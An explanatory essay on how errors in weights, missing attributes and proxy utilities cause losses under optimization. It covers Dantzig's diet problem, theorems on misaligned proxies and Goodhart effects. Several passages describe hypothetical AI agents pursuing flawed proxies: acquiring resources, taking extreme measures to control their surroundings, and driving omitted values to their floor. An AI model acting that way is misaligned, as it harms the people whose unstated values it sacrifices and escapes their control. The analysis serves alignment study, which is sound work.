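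A rank formula can do worse than equal weights. Stillwell and Edwards tried several formulas on six hypothetical sites for nuclear waste, using weights from ten specialists as the standard. Weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on changed the order of the sites more than equal weights did. This formula puts much of the weight on the top attribute, but the specialists had considered two attributes almost equally important.

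More detailed judgments of the weights can also be worth the extra effort. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated people who make random mistakes when judging weights, and found that judging the ratios between weights still beat ranking them under some conditions.

### When the range changes

A correct ranking of the attributes can become wrong when the range of options changes. The tenant's weights of 0.6 for rent and 0.3 for the commute mean that €900 of rent is worth twice as much as 10 km of commuting, so each kilometre is worth €45 a month. If the tenant starts looking at flats up to 45 km from work, the commute scale covers 40 km instead of 10 and is worth €1,800. The commute should then rank above rent, and the weights should change to 0.32 for rent, 0.63 for the commute and 0.05 for the shops.

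Suppose the tenant rescales the commute scores to run from 0 at 45 km to 1 at 5 km but keeps the old weights. In the formula, a kilometre of commuting is now worth only €11.25. A new flat, F, costs €600 and is 20 km from work and 300 m from the shops.

| | Score with the old weights on the new scale | Real cost compared with flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat F | 0.84 | €255 a month worse |
| Flat A | 0.83 | €30 a month worse |
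| Flat B | 0.69 | – |

The formula ranks F first, although the tenant would be €255 a month better off in B. No attribute is missing, and the weights haven't changed. They were right for the old range, but on the new range they imply different trade-offs between the attributes.

Swing weights depend on the range by design, since each one measures the value of moving from an attribute's lowest level to its highest. More generally, *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* requires weights to be proportional to the relative value of a unit change in each attribute's score.

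The nuclear waste study shows the same problem in the other direction. The scale for the distance from a site to the nearest point used by the public ran from 0 to 160 km, but the six sites covered only 4 to 40 km, or 22.5% of it. The specialists had set their weight for the full scale, so it was too large for choosing among these sites. Stillwell and Edwards multiplied each weight by the share of its scale that the sites covered, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. They would have preferred to ask the specialists for new judgments, but that was no longer possible.

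The tenant could avoid rescaling by leaving the commute scale at 5 to 15 km and giving flats with longer commutes negative scores. The old weights would then keep their meaning. But this assumes that the fortieth kilometre is no worse than the tenth. The tenant has only considered commutes of up to 15 km, and a straight line that fits well over that range may be badly wrong beyond it.

Widening the feasible set can therefore raise the upper limit on the loss even if the errors in the weights stay the same. It can also create a new error if nobody updates the weights.

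### Extreme choices that cost little

When the options form a continuous set, a tiny error in the weights can move the choice from one extreme to the other. This happens most easily when the frontier is straight, as it is under a fixed budget, where money spent on one thing is not available for another. McClelland mentions a Massachusetts school board that had to divide a fixed budget among language arts, mathematics, science and social studies.

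In a simpler budget example, a household buys two fuels for the same boiler, and x and y are the shares of the budget it spends on each, so x + y ≤ 1. The first fuel gives slightly more heat for the money, and true utility is 0.51x + 0.49y. The best choice is to buy only the first fuel.

If the household writes down weights of 0.49 and 0.51 instead, it buys only the second. An error of 0.02 in each weight moves the choice from one corner of the feasible set to the other, but the household gets 0.49 units of utility instead of 0.51, a loss of about 4%.

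The corners are nearly equally good because the true weights are nearly equal. On this frontier, putting the weights in the wrong order loses utility equal to the difference between the true weights. With true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the wrong order would lose two thirds of the attainable utility. Weights in the right order lose no utility, however inaccurate they are.

Real frontiers often lie between a straight line and a square corner. McClelland represents them with the curves xᵃ + yᵃ = 1. The curve is a straight line when a = 1 and a quarter circle when a = 2. When a = 8, some options are nearly the best on both attributes. The table, derived from McClelland's formulas, shows the smallest share of the attainable utility that two crude rules can yield, whatever the true weights.

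| Frontier | Equal weights | All the weight on the more important attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight (a = 1.1) | 53% | 94% |
| Quarter circle (a = 2) | 71% | 71% |
| Nearly square (a = 8) | 92% | 55% |

On a nearly straight frontier, a compromise is risky, while an extreme is safe if the person knows which attribute matters more. On a nearly square frontier, a compromise is safe because it gives up almost nothing. If the frontier curves inward (a below 1), a weighted sum is always highest at one of the ends.

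All of this assumes that true utility is a weighted sum. Suppose instead that the household is dividing its budget between food and drinking water, and true utility is log x + log y, where x and y are the shares spent on each. Utility falls without limit as either share approaches zero, so no amount of water makes up for having no food. The best choice is to spend half on each.

Maximizing the proxy 0.49x + 0.51y puts the whole budget into water, as it did with the second fuel, but this time the loss is unlimited. Better weights would not help, because the mistake is in the form of the function. Weights of 0.51 on food and 0.49 on water would put the whole budget into food, and equal weights would give every way of dividing the full budget the same score, including the two fatal ones.

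When the utility function has the right form, wrong weights are fairly harmless again. A household that maximizes 0.6 log x + 0.4 log y spends 60% of its money on food and 40% on water. By its true utility, that is as good as losing 2% of the money and dividing the rest evenly. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are equivalent to losing 40%, which is serious, but the household still gets some of each.

An extreme choice therefore does not by itself indicate a large loss. The fuel buyer and the water buyer make the same choice for the same reason, but only one of them loses much by it. The size of the loss depends on whether a large amount of one thing can really make up for having none of another.

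### A proxy that rewards everything people want

The water buyer's proxy at least increases with both food and water. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how much protection that property gives. They imagine researchers who can guarantee that an AI agent they train cares about every attribute people care about, in the right direction. The agent may still trade the attributes off at different rates than people do, so Cross and colleagues call its utility function a tradeoff proxy.

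In their simplest example, the true utility is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. Optimizing the proxy loses 20% of the attainable utility if the feasible set is a quarter circle, and half if the frontier is the straight line a + b = 1.

Their more general Theorem 6.1 assumes that the attributes have limits, and that the true and proxy utilities are both continuous and rise whenever any attribute increases. It concerns what happens as search strength grows, making the agent ever more likely to reach outcomes near the proxy's maximum. For any level of true utility η below the best attainable, a tradeoff proxy that leads to an expected true utility of η or less exists if and only if at least one point on the Pareto frontier has a true utility of η or less.

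Any point on the frontier, including the one people would like least, can be the best point for some proxy that increases in every attribute.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. The agent cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Expensive ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. At one end of the frontier, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. By the theorem, some tradeoff proxy ranks that point first.

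It may seem odd that an agent that values satisfaction would choose to have none, but such a proxy is easy to construct. Let x be meals and y satisfaction, each from 0 to 1, with the quarter circle as the frontier. Consider the proxy

V = x + y²/4

Any increase in satisfaction raises V. But starting from the point with the most meals, raising satisfaction from 0 to 0.1 reduces meals by 0.005, and the added satisfaction contributes only 0.0025 to the score. For every step away from that point, the lost meals count for more than the added satisfaction. The agent therefore serves the maximum number of meals, with satisfaction at 0.

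The loss again depends on the owner's true utility. If that is 0.5x + 0.5y, the worst end of this frontier loses 29%, the same as ignoring satisfaction. If bad meals are nearly worthless to the owner, it loses almost everything. Cross and colleagues call a proxy "η-catastrophic" if it leads to an expected true utility of η or less, so the severity depends on the η chosen. They call a proxy simply "catastrophic" only if it drives true utility to its lowest value in the feasible set.

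The theorem also limits how bad the outcome can be. An agent that strongly optimizes a tradeoff proxy ends up on the Pareto frontier, so it can't do worse than the frontier's worst point. In the restaurant example, even that point is better than serving half as many equally bad meals.

The worst outcome in the whole feasible set can be on the frontier only if it doesn't dominate any other outcome. Cross and colleagues draw a tilted, diamond-shaped set with two such points, at its top left and bottom right, and one can be the best for the proxy and the worst for people. They call such sets possible but "not terribly natural".

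This is consistent with the upper limit on the loss from wrong weights, because that limit grows with the errors in the weights and the theorem allows errors of any size. A proxy counts as a tradeoff proxy whether it puts 51% or 99% of the weight on meals. The theorem also allows any increasing form, including V, whereas the limit applies to weighted sums whose attributes have the right scores. Knowing that every attribute counts in the right direction rules out very little compared with knowing roughly how much each one counts in a formula of roughly the right form.

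In V, the full range of satisfaction counts a quarter as much as the full range of meals. An owner who values the two ranges equally would reject V after a single swing-weighting question. The loss on the quarter circle would be less than 1% if the restaurant's two weights were off by a total of 0.117, the average gap that Sun and colleagues found between two careful elicitation procedures.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that harmful proxies exist, not that they are likely. Estimating the likelihood would require knowing which utility functions a training process tends to produce. They suggest that training may favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and they don't know which language would match a real training process.

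## Why does strong optimization push a missing attribute to an extreme?

In the early 1950s, a doctor told the mathematician George Dantzig to lose weight, and Dantzig decided to let a computer plan his meals. In 1947 he had devised the simplex algorithm for solving linear programs, which are problems of maximizing or minimizing one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) describes the resulting menus, and Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes the story at length.

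The algorithm's first large test had also been a diet problem. The economist George Stigler had looked for the cheapest combination of 77 foods that would meet nine nutritional requirements. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days finding the true minimum, $39.69 a year, and Stigler's trial-and-error answer was only 24 cents too high. Professional dietitians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for taste, variety and custom. Stigler had left these out on purpose, and he did not recommend his diet to anyone.

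Dantzig wanted a diet that would make him feel full on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He measured fullness by a food's weight minus the weight of its water, and gave the computer data on more than 500 foods. The first menu was odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as containing no water, so all of its weight counted as filling. This was a mistake in the data rather than a missing attribute, and Dantzig responded by deciding that vinegar wasn't a food.

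The next day's menu called for 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig stirred four of them into a cup of hot water, tried it and spat it out. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that they didn't need one, since most people had enough sense not to eat too much. A list of requirements can leave out an attribute like salt as long as people choose among ordinary meals, which contain tolerable amounts. But the computer was choosing among all possible quantities of 500 foods, and its weighted sum counted every bouillon cube as equally filling, no matter how many were already on the menu.

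Dantzig limited himself to three bouillon cubes a day. The computer's next diet included two pounds of bran a day and, after he limited bran, the one after that included two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Each limit ruled out one extreme diet, and another then ranked highest. His wife, Anne, eventually made up her own diet from the best ideas in the menus, and he lost 22 pounds on it.

### Variables that the objective leaves out

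Dantzig's salt fits Russell's claim that variables left out of an objective often end up at extreme values. Russell compares this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they asked for. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes him as worrying mainly about a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, where "quality" means only the expected utility of the results. He doesn't think the machine has to be conscious to be dangerous. He adds that any sufficiently capable system will try to acquire resources, because they help with whatever task it has.

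A variable missing from the objective goes to an extreme when pushing the variables in the objective also moves it. This happens often, as Russell says, but not always. Bouillon cubes are dry and very salty, so when Dantzig's program added dry weight in that form, it also added salt. The program ignored the colour of food too, but nothing pushed the menus toward any particular colour.

It also matters how far the optimizer has to push. A program that only had to reach an ordinary level of fullness could have stopped at ordinary meals. But a fixed target doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a restaurant agent has to serve 100 meals a night, and its score is minus the squared difference between 100 and the number of meals served, m. Its expected score is

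−(E[m] − 100)² − Var(m)

Once the average number of meals is exactly 100, the agent can still raise its score by reducing the variance. It might turn away customers without reservations, or stockpile ingredients in case a delivery fails. With enough power over its surroundings, it could take extreme measures to make the number of meals almost perfectly predictable.

*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that missing variables are likely to reach extreme values only if the environment is perfectly known, which it never is. Uncertainty can make an agent careful, since a drastic step might damage the things it is trying to increase. But it gives the agent no reason to protect something its objective omits, unless damaging that thing might interfere with the objective. A restaurant agent that is unsure how customers will react to bad food has a reason to keep the food edible only if complaints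 would reduce the number of meals it serves.

### Losing a single value

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that leaving out one important value could make the future worthless. His best-known example is a powerful mind that has almost all human values but never gets bored. An agent that maximizes expected utility tries new things only while it is likely to find something better, then repeats the best thing it has found. This mind would therefore replay one highly optimized experience forever.

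In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a mind values the feelings of discovery, love and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has really discovered, loved or helped anything. A third mind makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this last case is possible.

The argument combines the claim that strong optimization will drive a missing value to its lowest level with the claim that the remaining values are then worth almost nothing. The second claim depends on the form of the true utility function. If human values formed a weighted sum, a future without novelty would lose only what novelty contributed. For the whole future to become worthless, novelty has to act more like a multiplier, as quality of life does when health economists multiply it by length of life. Yudkowsky believes that more than one human value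 works this way, though not all of them do.

He offers the examples as illustrations and refers readers to his earlier posts for most of the argument. Commenters disputed both claims. One did not share his intuition about boredom, and another replied that nobody can relentlessly optimize a single function unless one agent gains and keeps an overwhelming advantage over all others.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe (2026)* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on any particular value. It measures how many bits of information about the true reward go into specifying the proxy. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe and do worse than if it had acted with no information about the reward.

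### A model with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a simple model to work out when a missing attribute must go to an extreme. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, and true utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if

C(s) ≤ 0

The function C also rises with every attribute, so improving any attribute uses up resources. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The proxy utility depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. A robot starts from the current state and changes the world, by any route within the feasible set, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

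Their Theorem 1 says that if the world settles into a final state, every missing attribute is at its floor.

Suppose the robot has stopped while some missing attribute is still above its floor, even by a small amount. Lowering that attribute wouldn't change the proxy, which doesn't depend on it, but would free resources that the robot could use to increase an attribute the proxy does include. That would raise the proxy, so the robot can't have reached the maximum.

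The proof relies on the shared resources, which connect every attribute to every other. Colour had no such connection in Dantzig's diets. If an attribute used nothing that the robot could use elsewhere, lowering it would free no resources, and the proof would not apply to it.

Leaving an attribute out is therefore different from giving it too little weight. When the proxy includes customer satisfaction, the restaurant agent that Cross and colleagues describe can still end up with none, but only under some proxies. When satisfaction is left out, every proxy that rises with the number of meals produces that result, provided satisfaction uses resources that could go into meals.

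Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the theorem "is not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal". *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example in which pushing the missing attribute to its minimum does no harm. Two attributes share a budget, x + y ≤ 5. True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. A unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x but adds twice as much utility, so the best choice is to put everything into y and leave x at its minimum. Maximizing the proxy leads to the same choice.

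Neth also points out that the proof never assumes that true utility rises with the proxy's attributes. The theorem therefore covers a proxy that people chose only because it usually correlates with what they want. For example, a school may care only about education but measure test scores. The two may rise together across ordinary schools, and positive correlations like this helped make wrong weights harmless in Dawes's data. But if a school already uses all its time well, another hour of test practice has to replace an hour of something else. A strong optimizer of test scores would keep replacing other activities with test practice, and the correlation would disappear.

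Uncertainty doesn't change the result much. Neth suggests treating each attribute in the model as an expected level instead of a known one. The theorems still hold, but they now imply that the robot drives the expected level of a missing attribute as low as it can.

### A recommendation system that improves and then gets worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four attributes. The model represents the limits on users' attention and screen space by requiring the squares of the attributes to sum to at most 100.

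Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers therefore include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the simulation, the system starts with a chronological or random feed, which is good for diversity and well-being. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting level. This happens whichever two attributes the designers include.

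The table shows the pattern for a hypothetical starting point, where no attribute can fall below zero. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each. The robot raises the first two equally and lowers the other two equally, using all the resources throughout.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
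| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

The best state has all four attributes at 5, which gives a true utility of 20. If a system started there, optimizing the proxy would lower true utility from the first step until it reached 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a quantity that they call sensitivity, which is the amount of true utility that a little more of an attribute adds, divided by the resources it uses:

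sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In this example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so a small amount of resources adds seven times as much utility at level 1 as at level 7. At first, the robot moves resources from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, where they add much more utility. Once all four attributes are at 5, every further transfer lowers true utility. The proxy keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't show the decline.

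The final 1% increase in the proxy, from 14 to 14.14, lowers true utility by 1.9, nearly a third of the whole decline from the peak. When diversity and well-being are already close to zero, lowering them further frees hardly any resources. A weaker optimizer that stopped at 99% of the highest possible proxy score on this route would avoid this last loss, although true utility would be no higher than at the start.

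Even so, the final state has 71% of the attainable utility. Under Theorem 1, a missing attribute will reach its floor, but the loss depends on where the floor is and how bad that level is.

### How far down the floor is

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes. The first condition, compactness, requires that for every level of true utility, the states that are at least that good and that the available resources permit, ignoring the floors, form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if one keeps changing the world in any direction, one must eventually run out of resources or fall below the chosen level of utility.

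The second condition is that a missing attribute has a low enough floor. If compactness holds, then for any level of true utility, however low, a low enough floor guarantees that optimizing the proxy will eventually bring true utility to that level or below. This is true for every proxy that omits the attribute and rises with the attributes it includes, whatever method the robot uses. If compactness fails, there is at least one proxy that a robot can push to its maximum while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

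Compactness tends to hold when each additional unit of an attribute is worth less than the last or costs more. Neth's main example has rising costs. The two attributes, x and y, might be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, and the feasible states satisfy

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

with neither attribute below zero. Every extra unit of x costs twice as much as the previous one. The best state is x = y ≈ 3.32, with a true utility of 6.64. Suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The next table shows where optimizing it leads if the floor for y is at zero, as in Neth's version, or lower.

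| Floor for y | Final x | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

When the floor drops from −1 to −10, the robot gives up nine units of y to gain less than 0.04 units of x. Someone who valued x and y equally would reject that exchange, but it raises the proxy.

The recommendation system can't show this effect because its C is a sum of squares, and the square of a negative number is positive. Pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the robot would stop at zero even without a floor. The theorem assumes that C always rises with every attribute, but a sum of squares does so only when the attributes are above zero.

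Neth has two objections to using Theorem 2 as a general explanation of why proxies fail. One is that the theorem describes what happens if the floor is low enough, and a real floor may not be that low. In the example above, a floor of zero allows some harm, but not unlimited harm. The short list of flats similarly limited the harm to the tenant who forgot the commute.

His other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some value, then every state is at least that good, and the set in the definition includes everything the resources permit. That set has no boundary in the direction of ever lower attributes, so it isn't compact. But a limit on how bad things can get shouldn't make a proxy safe. Neth replaces x + y with

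u = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every state in the same order as x + y. The best state is the same as before, and optimizing x leads to the same corner. Only the numbers attached to the states have changed, yet Theorem 2 no longer applies.

Theorem 2 is therefore mainly about whether true utility can fall without limit. If the worst outcome has a finite value, it is more useful to ask whether the state the optimizer reaches is worse than the available alternatives.

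### Worse than the best state, or worse than the present

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one missing attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, optimizing the proxy puts every missing attribute at its floor, so it can't lead to any of these states.

Minimal Balance is a modest assumption, and it guarantees only that there will be some loss, which might be tiny. Optimizing the proxy can still improve on the present state, as Neth shows with two starting points in the happiness and beauty example.

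| Start (x, y) | True utility at the start | True utility after optimizing x | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

Both cases have the same proxy, resources and final state. The person who starts at (2, 2) has left so many resources unused that optimizing even a proxy that ignores beauty brings an improvement.

Actual Balance is the stronger condition. It holds when some missing attribute is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current state. Optimizing the proxy must then eventually make things worse than doing nothing. The condition holds at (3, 3), since no state with y = 0 has a true utility above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

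Neth's example is an academic department that maximizes its number of publications. At first this may improve its research, but eventually the staff publish many versions of the same paper. If the significance of each paper matters enough, no number of papers can make up for losing it entirely, and the department ends up worse off than when it started.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is supposed to prove, because Theorem 1 already implies that the attribute will reach its floor, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than the present. Still, it identifies what someone would have to check, which is whether the formula omits anything whose complete loss would outweigh every possible gain. Neth thinks the condition is plausible because the world is already fairly well-rounded and there may be good reasons for how things are. That argument is more convincing for a healthy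 person's diet or a working department than for a situation where most things are already going badly.

Both conditions also require less precise measurement of value than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, so replacing x + y with the bounded function above affects neither condition.

The two conditions correspond to two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the ordinary loss, which compares the final state with the best feasible one, and is about 2.4 from either starting point. Actual proxy loss compares the final state with the starting one, so it is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

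Ideal proxy loss also shows the value of better measurement. If someone could find out the true utility function and maximize it by giving up less than 2.4 units of utility, they would do better than by optimizing happiness alone. A person at (2, 2) who could not give up that much would still gain a little from optimizing the proxy.

We can't tell from either condition how soon the harm will appear. Theorem 1 describes only the end of the process, which the robot might reach by any path. True utility may rise for a long time before it falls, or it may fall immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, such as changing the proxy during optimization, depend on acting before the process has gone too far.

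### A missing attribute as a weight of zero

A missing attribute can be treated as having a weight of zero and compared with one whose weight is too low. In the next table, the attributes in the original proxies have a weight of 1, and those that were missing have the weight shown. The correct weight for every attribute is 1. The happiness and beauty example no longer has a floor.

| Weight on the neglected attributes | True utility, recommendation system | True utility, happiness and beauty |
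|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 19.0 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.01 | 14.3 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 14.1 | falls without limit |

Halving the weight loses 5% of the attainable utility in the recommendation system and less than 3% in the other example, so the maximum is still fairly flat. In the recommendation system, reducing the weight from 0.01 to zero makes little further difference, because diversity and well-being are already near the lowest level that optimization would push them to.

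When there is no floor, a small weight has a very different effect from no weight. With a weight of 0.01 on beauty, the robot stops lowering y at about −2.3, because going further would free too few resources to justify the loss even at that weight, whereas with a weight of zero it never has a reason to stop. Someone who remembers an attribute but underestimates its importance a hundredfold may therefore do far better than someone who forgets it.

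The most that a wrong weight can lose grows with the attribute's range, so an unimportant omission can become serious as that range widens. Suppose an analyst leaves out an attribute that should have had a weight of 0.05 over the range found on a short list of options. The analyst can lose at most 0.05 in utility from the omission when choosing from that list.

Now suppose that a stronger optimizer has a much larger feasible set and pushes the same attribute down by 40 times its original range. The harm from that attribute is

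0.05 × 40 = 2.0

On the original scale, two options could differ by at most 1, the gap between one that was worst on every attribute and one that was best on every attribute. The attribute that barely mattered now causes a loss twice that large. Improvements in the other attributes might make up for some of the loss, but they may be very small when each further improvement requires a much larger sacrifice, as when the robot gave up nine units of beauty for 0.04 units of happiness.

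This calculation assumes that each step down does as much harm as the one before. For salt, it would greatly underestimate the harm of an extreme amount, because the variation between ordinary meals does little harm but a very large dose can kill.

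## Do more options make errors worse?

The upper limit on the loss from wrong weights is the same for a thousand flats as for three, if the attributes' ranges stay the same. But a longer list is more likely to include large errors in the scores, and someone who picks the highest-scoring option tends to pick one whose score is too high.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when an analyst estimates the value of several projects, the one with the highest estimate will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the errors average zero. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates then averages 0.85. With ten such projects, it averages 1.54.

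The disappointment is smaller when the projects' true values differ, because the choice then depends less on luck. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures, the disappointment averages 0.54 for three projects whose true values are one standard deviation apart, and the best project has the highest estimate 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the best project has the highest estimate 98% of the time.

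Disappointment isn't the same as loss. If all ten projects are worth the same, the analyst overestimates the chosen one by 1.54 but could not have chosen better. Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, and consists of moving each estimate toward the value that the analyst would have expected before studying the project. If projects of this kind have true values with mean m and variance τ², and the estimates have errors with variance σ², then

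corrected estimate = m + (estimate − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This adjustment lowers the analyst's expectations without changing the ranking when every estimate is equally reliable, but it can change the choice when some estimates are rougher than others. If m is 0 and τ is 1, a careful estimate of 1.0 with an error of 0.5 becomes 0.8. A rough estimate of 1.5 with an error of 2 becomes 0.3 and drops to second place.

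### The best of a million

Search strength is how far a process can push the proxy utility above what an ordinary option scores. The same arithmetic gives the search strength of someone who examines N random options and takes the one with the highest proxy utility. If the scores are normally distributed, search strength grows very slowly with N, roughly as the square root of 2 ln N. The best of a hundred options scores 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, and doubling that distance takes about two million options.

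Now suppose the proxy omits an attribute that has a correlation of −0.5 with it. If the two are jointly normal and measured in standard deviations, as in the table, the expected level of the attribute is −0.5 times the proxy score. True utility is the proxy plus a weight times the attribute, and the weight is 1 in one column and 2.5 in the other.

| Options examined | Best proxy score | Missing attribute | True utility, weight 1 | True utility, weight 2.5 |
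|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.77 | 0.77 | −0.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −1.25 | 1.25 | −0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −1.62 | 1.62 | −0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | −2.43 | 2.43 | −1.22 |

On average, a longer list always helps when the weight is below 2 and always hurts when it is above 2. In the second case, picking an option at random would be better. True utility never rises and then falls, although it did in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system. Overoptimization means raising the proxy past the point where true utility starts to fall, and under joint normality no such point exists.

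Choosing by a proxy that has a 0.94 correlation with true utility yields 94% of the attainable utility, however many options there are. The absolute loss grows with the number of options, from 0.09 standard deviations with ten to 0.29 with a million.

A curved penalty is enough to produce a point beyond which more options make the choice worse. Suppose that too much or too little of the missing attribute does harm, as with salt, and that the harm grows with the square of the distance from its usual level. Let true utility be the proxy minus 0.8 times the square of the attribute, with the same correlation of −0.5 between proxy and attribute. On average, the best of ten options by the proxy is then 1.2 better than an ordinary option, the best of a hundred 1.4, the best of a thousand 1.3 and the best of a million only 0.3. Someone using this proxy would do best to stop looking after about a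 hundred options.

### Four types of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such collapses into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional type, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier post on the same four types, counts the optimizer's curse as an example and calls this type by far the most benign. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that it is also unavoidable because no measure is exact. In their simple model, selection still improves the goal, but by less than it raises the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and considers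 this type the easiest to correct because Bayes' rule accounts for the noise.

In the extremal type, selection leads to options outside the range where people observed the relationship between proxy and goal. Sometimes the relationship is the same everywhere, but the model of it was too simple. In the squared harm example above, a straight line fits well near the usual level of the attribute and badly far from it. Sometimes the relationship itself changes. An instrument that measures wind speed may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer predict the damage. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two types to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal type as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

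The causal type arises when acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. Someone may choose a site for windmills using a good model of wind speed, and then build so many that they slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a milder case, in which informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting for length can then produce answers that are longer but no better. In the adversarial type, another agent with different aims exploits the proxy. In the standard example, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them.

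The first two types, which require only selection, get worse as the list of options grows. The other two can cause harm even when the list is short. For example, a teacher who wants higher test scores can change the grades, and that one option is enough to make the scores useless as a measure of learning.

### Errors with heavy tails

Regressional effects are benign only if very large errors are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is an error independent of V, and considers only options with a proxy score above a threshold t. Theorems 5 and 6 give the average true utility of these options as t rises without limit.

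Whether more options make errors worse depends on the tail of the error's distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as with financial returns. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of true utility, the average true utility of the selected options returns to that of an ordinary option as the number of options grows. If the error's tail is light enough and true utility has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

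Let true utility be normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table compares errors that follow this same distribution with errors that have a power-law tail, where doubling the size of a large error divides its probability by eight.

| Threshold for the proxy | Average true utility, normal error | Average true utility, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | just over 5 | about 0.3 |
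| 100 | just over 50 | about 0.03 |

If errors are normal, an option that scores 10 is far more likely to have a true utility of 5 and an error of 5 than a true utility of 0 and an error of 10. If errors follow a power law, an error of 10 is much more likely than a true utility of 5, so the selected options are ordinary ones with enormous errors. Mild selection still raises true utility, but stronger selection brings it back down.

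"Catastrophic" here means that strong selection achieves nothing, not that it ends in disaster. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the same result, its writers say they were thinking of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model completely loses one skill while learning another. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a stronger effect in a similar model. If the error and the goal both have power-law tails and the error's tail is thicker, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

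Even when errors have light tails, stronger selection can stop helping if the error depends on true utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility is normal, options between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other options have no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the middling options, because only their scores can be inflated by error. As selection gets stronger, the average true utility of the selected options tends to 1, not to 0 as the paper says, because an extreme score most likely comes from an option near the top of the error-prone range. The paper's conclusion that stronger selection stops helping is still correct.

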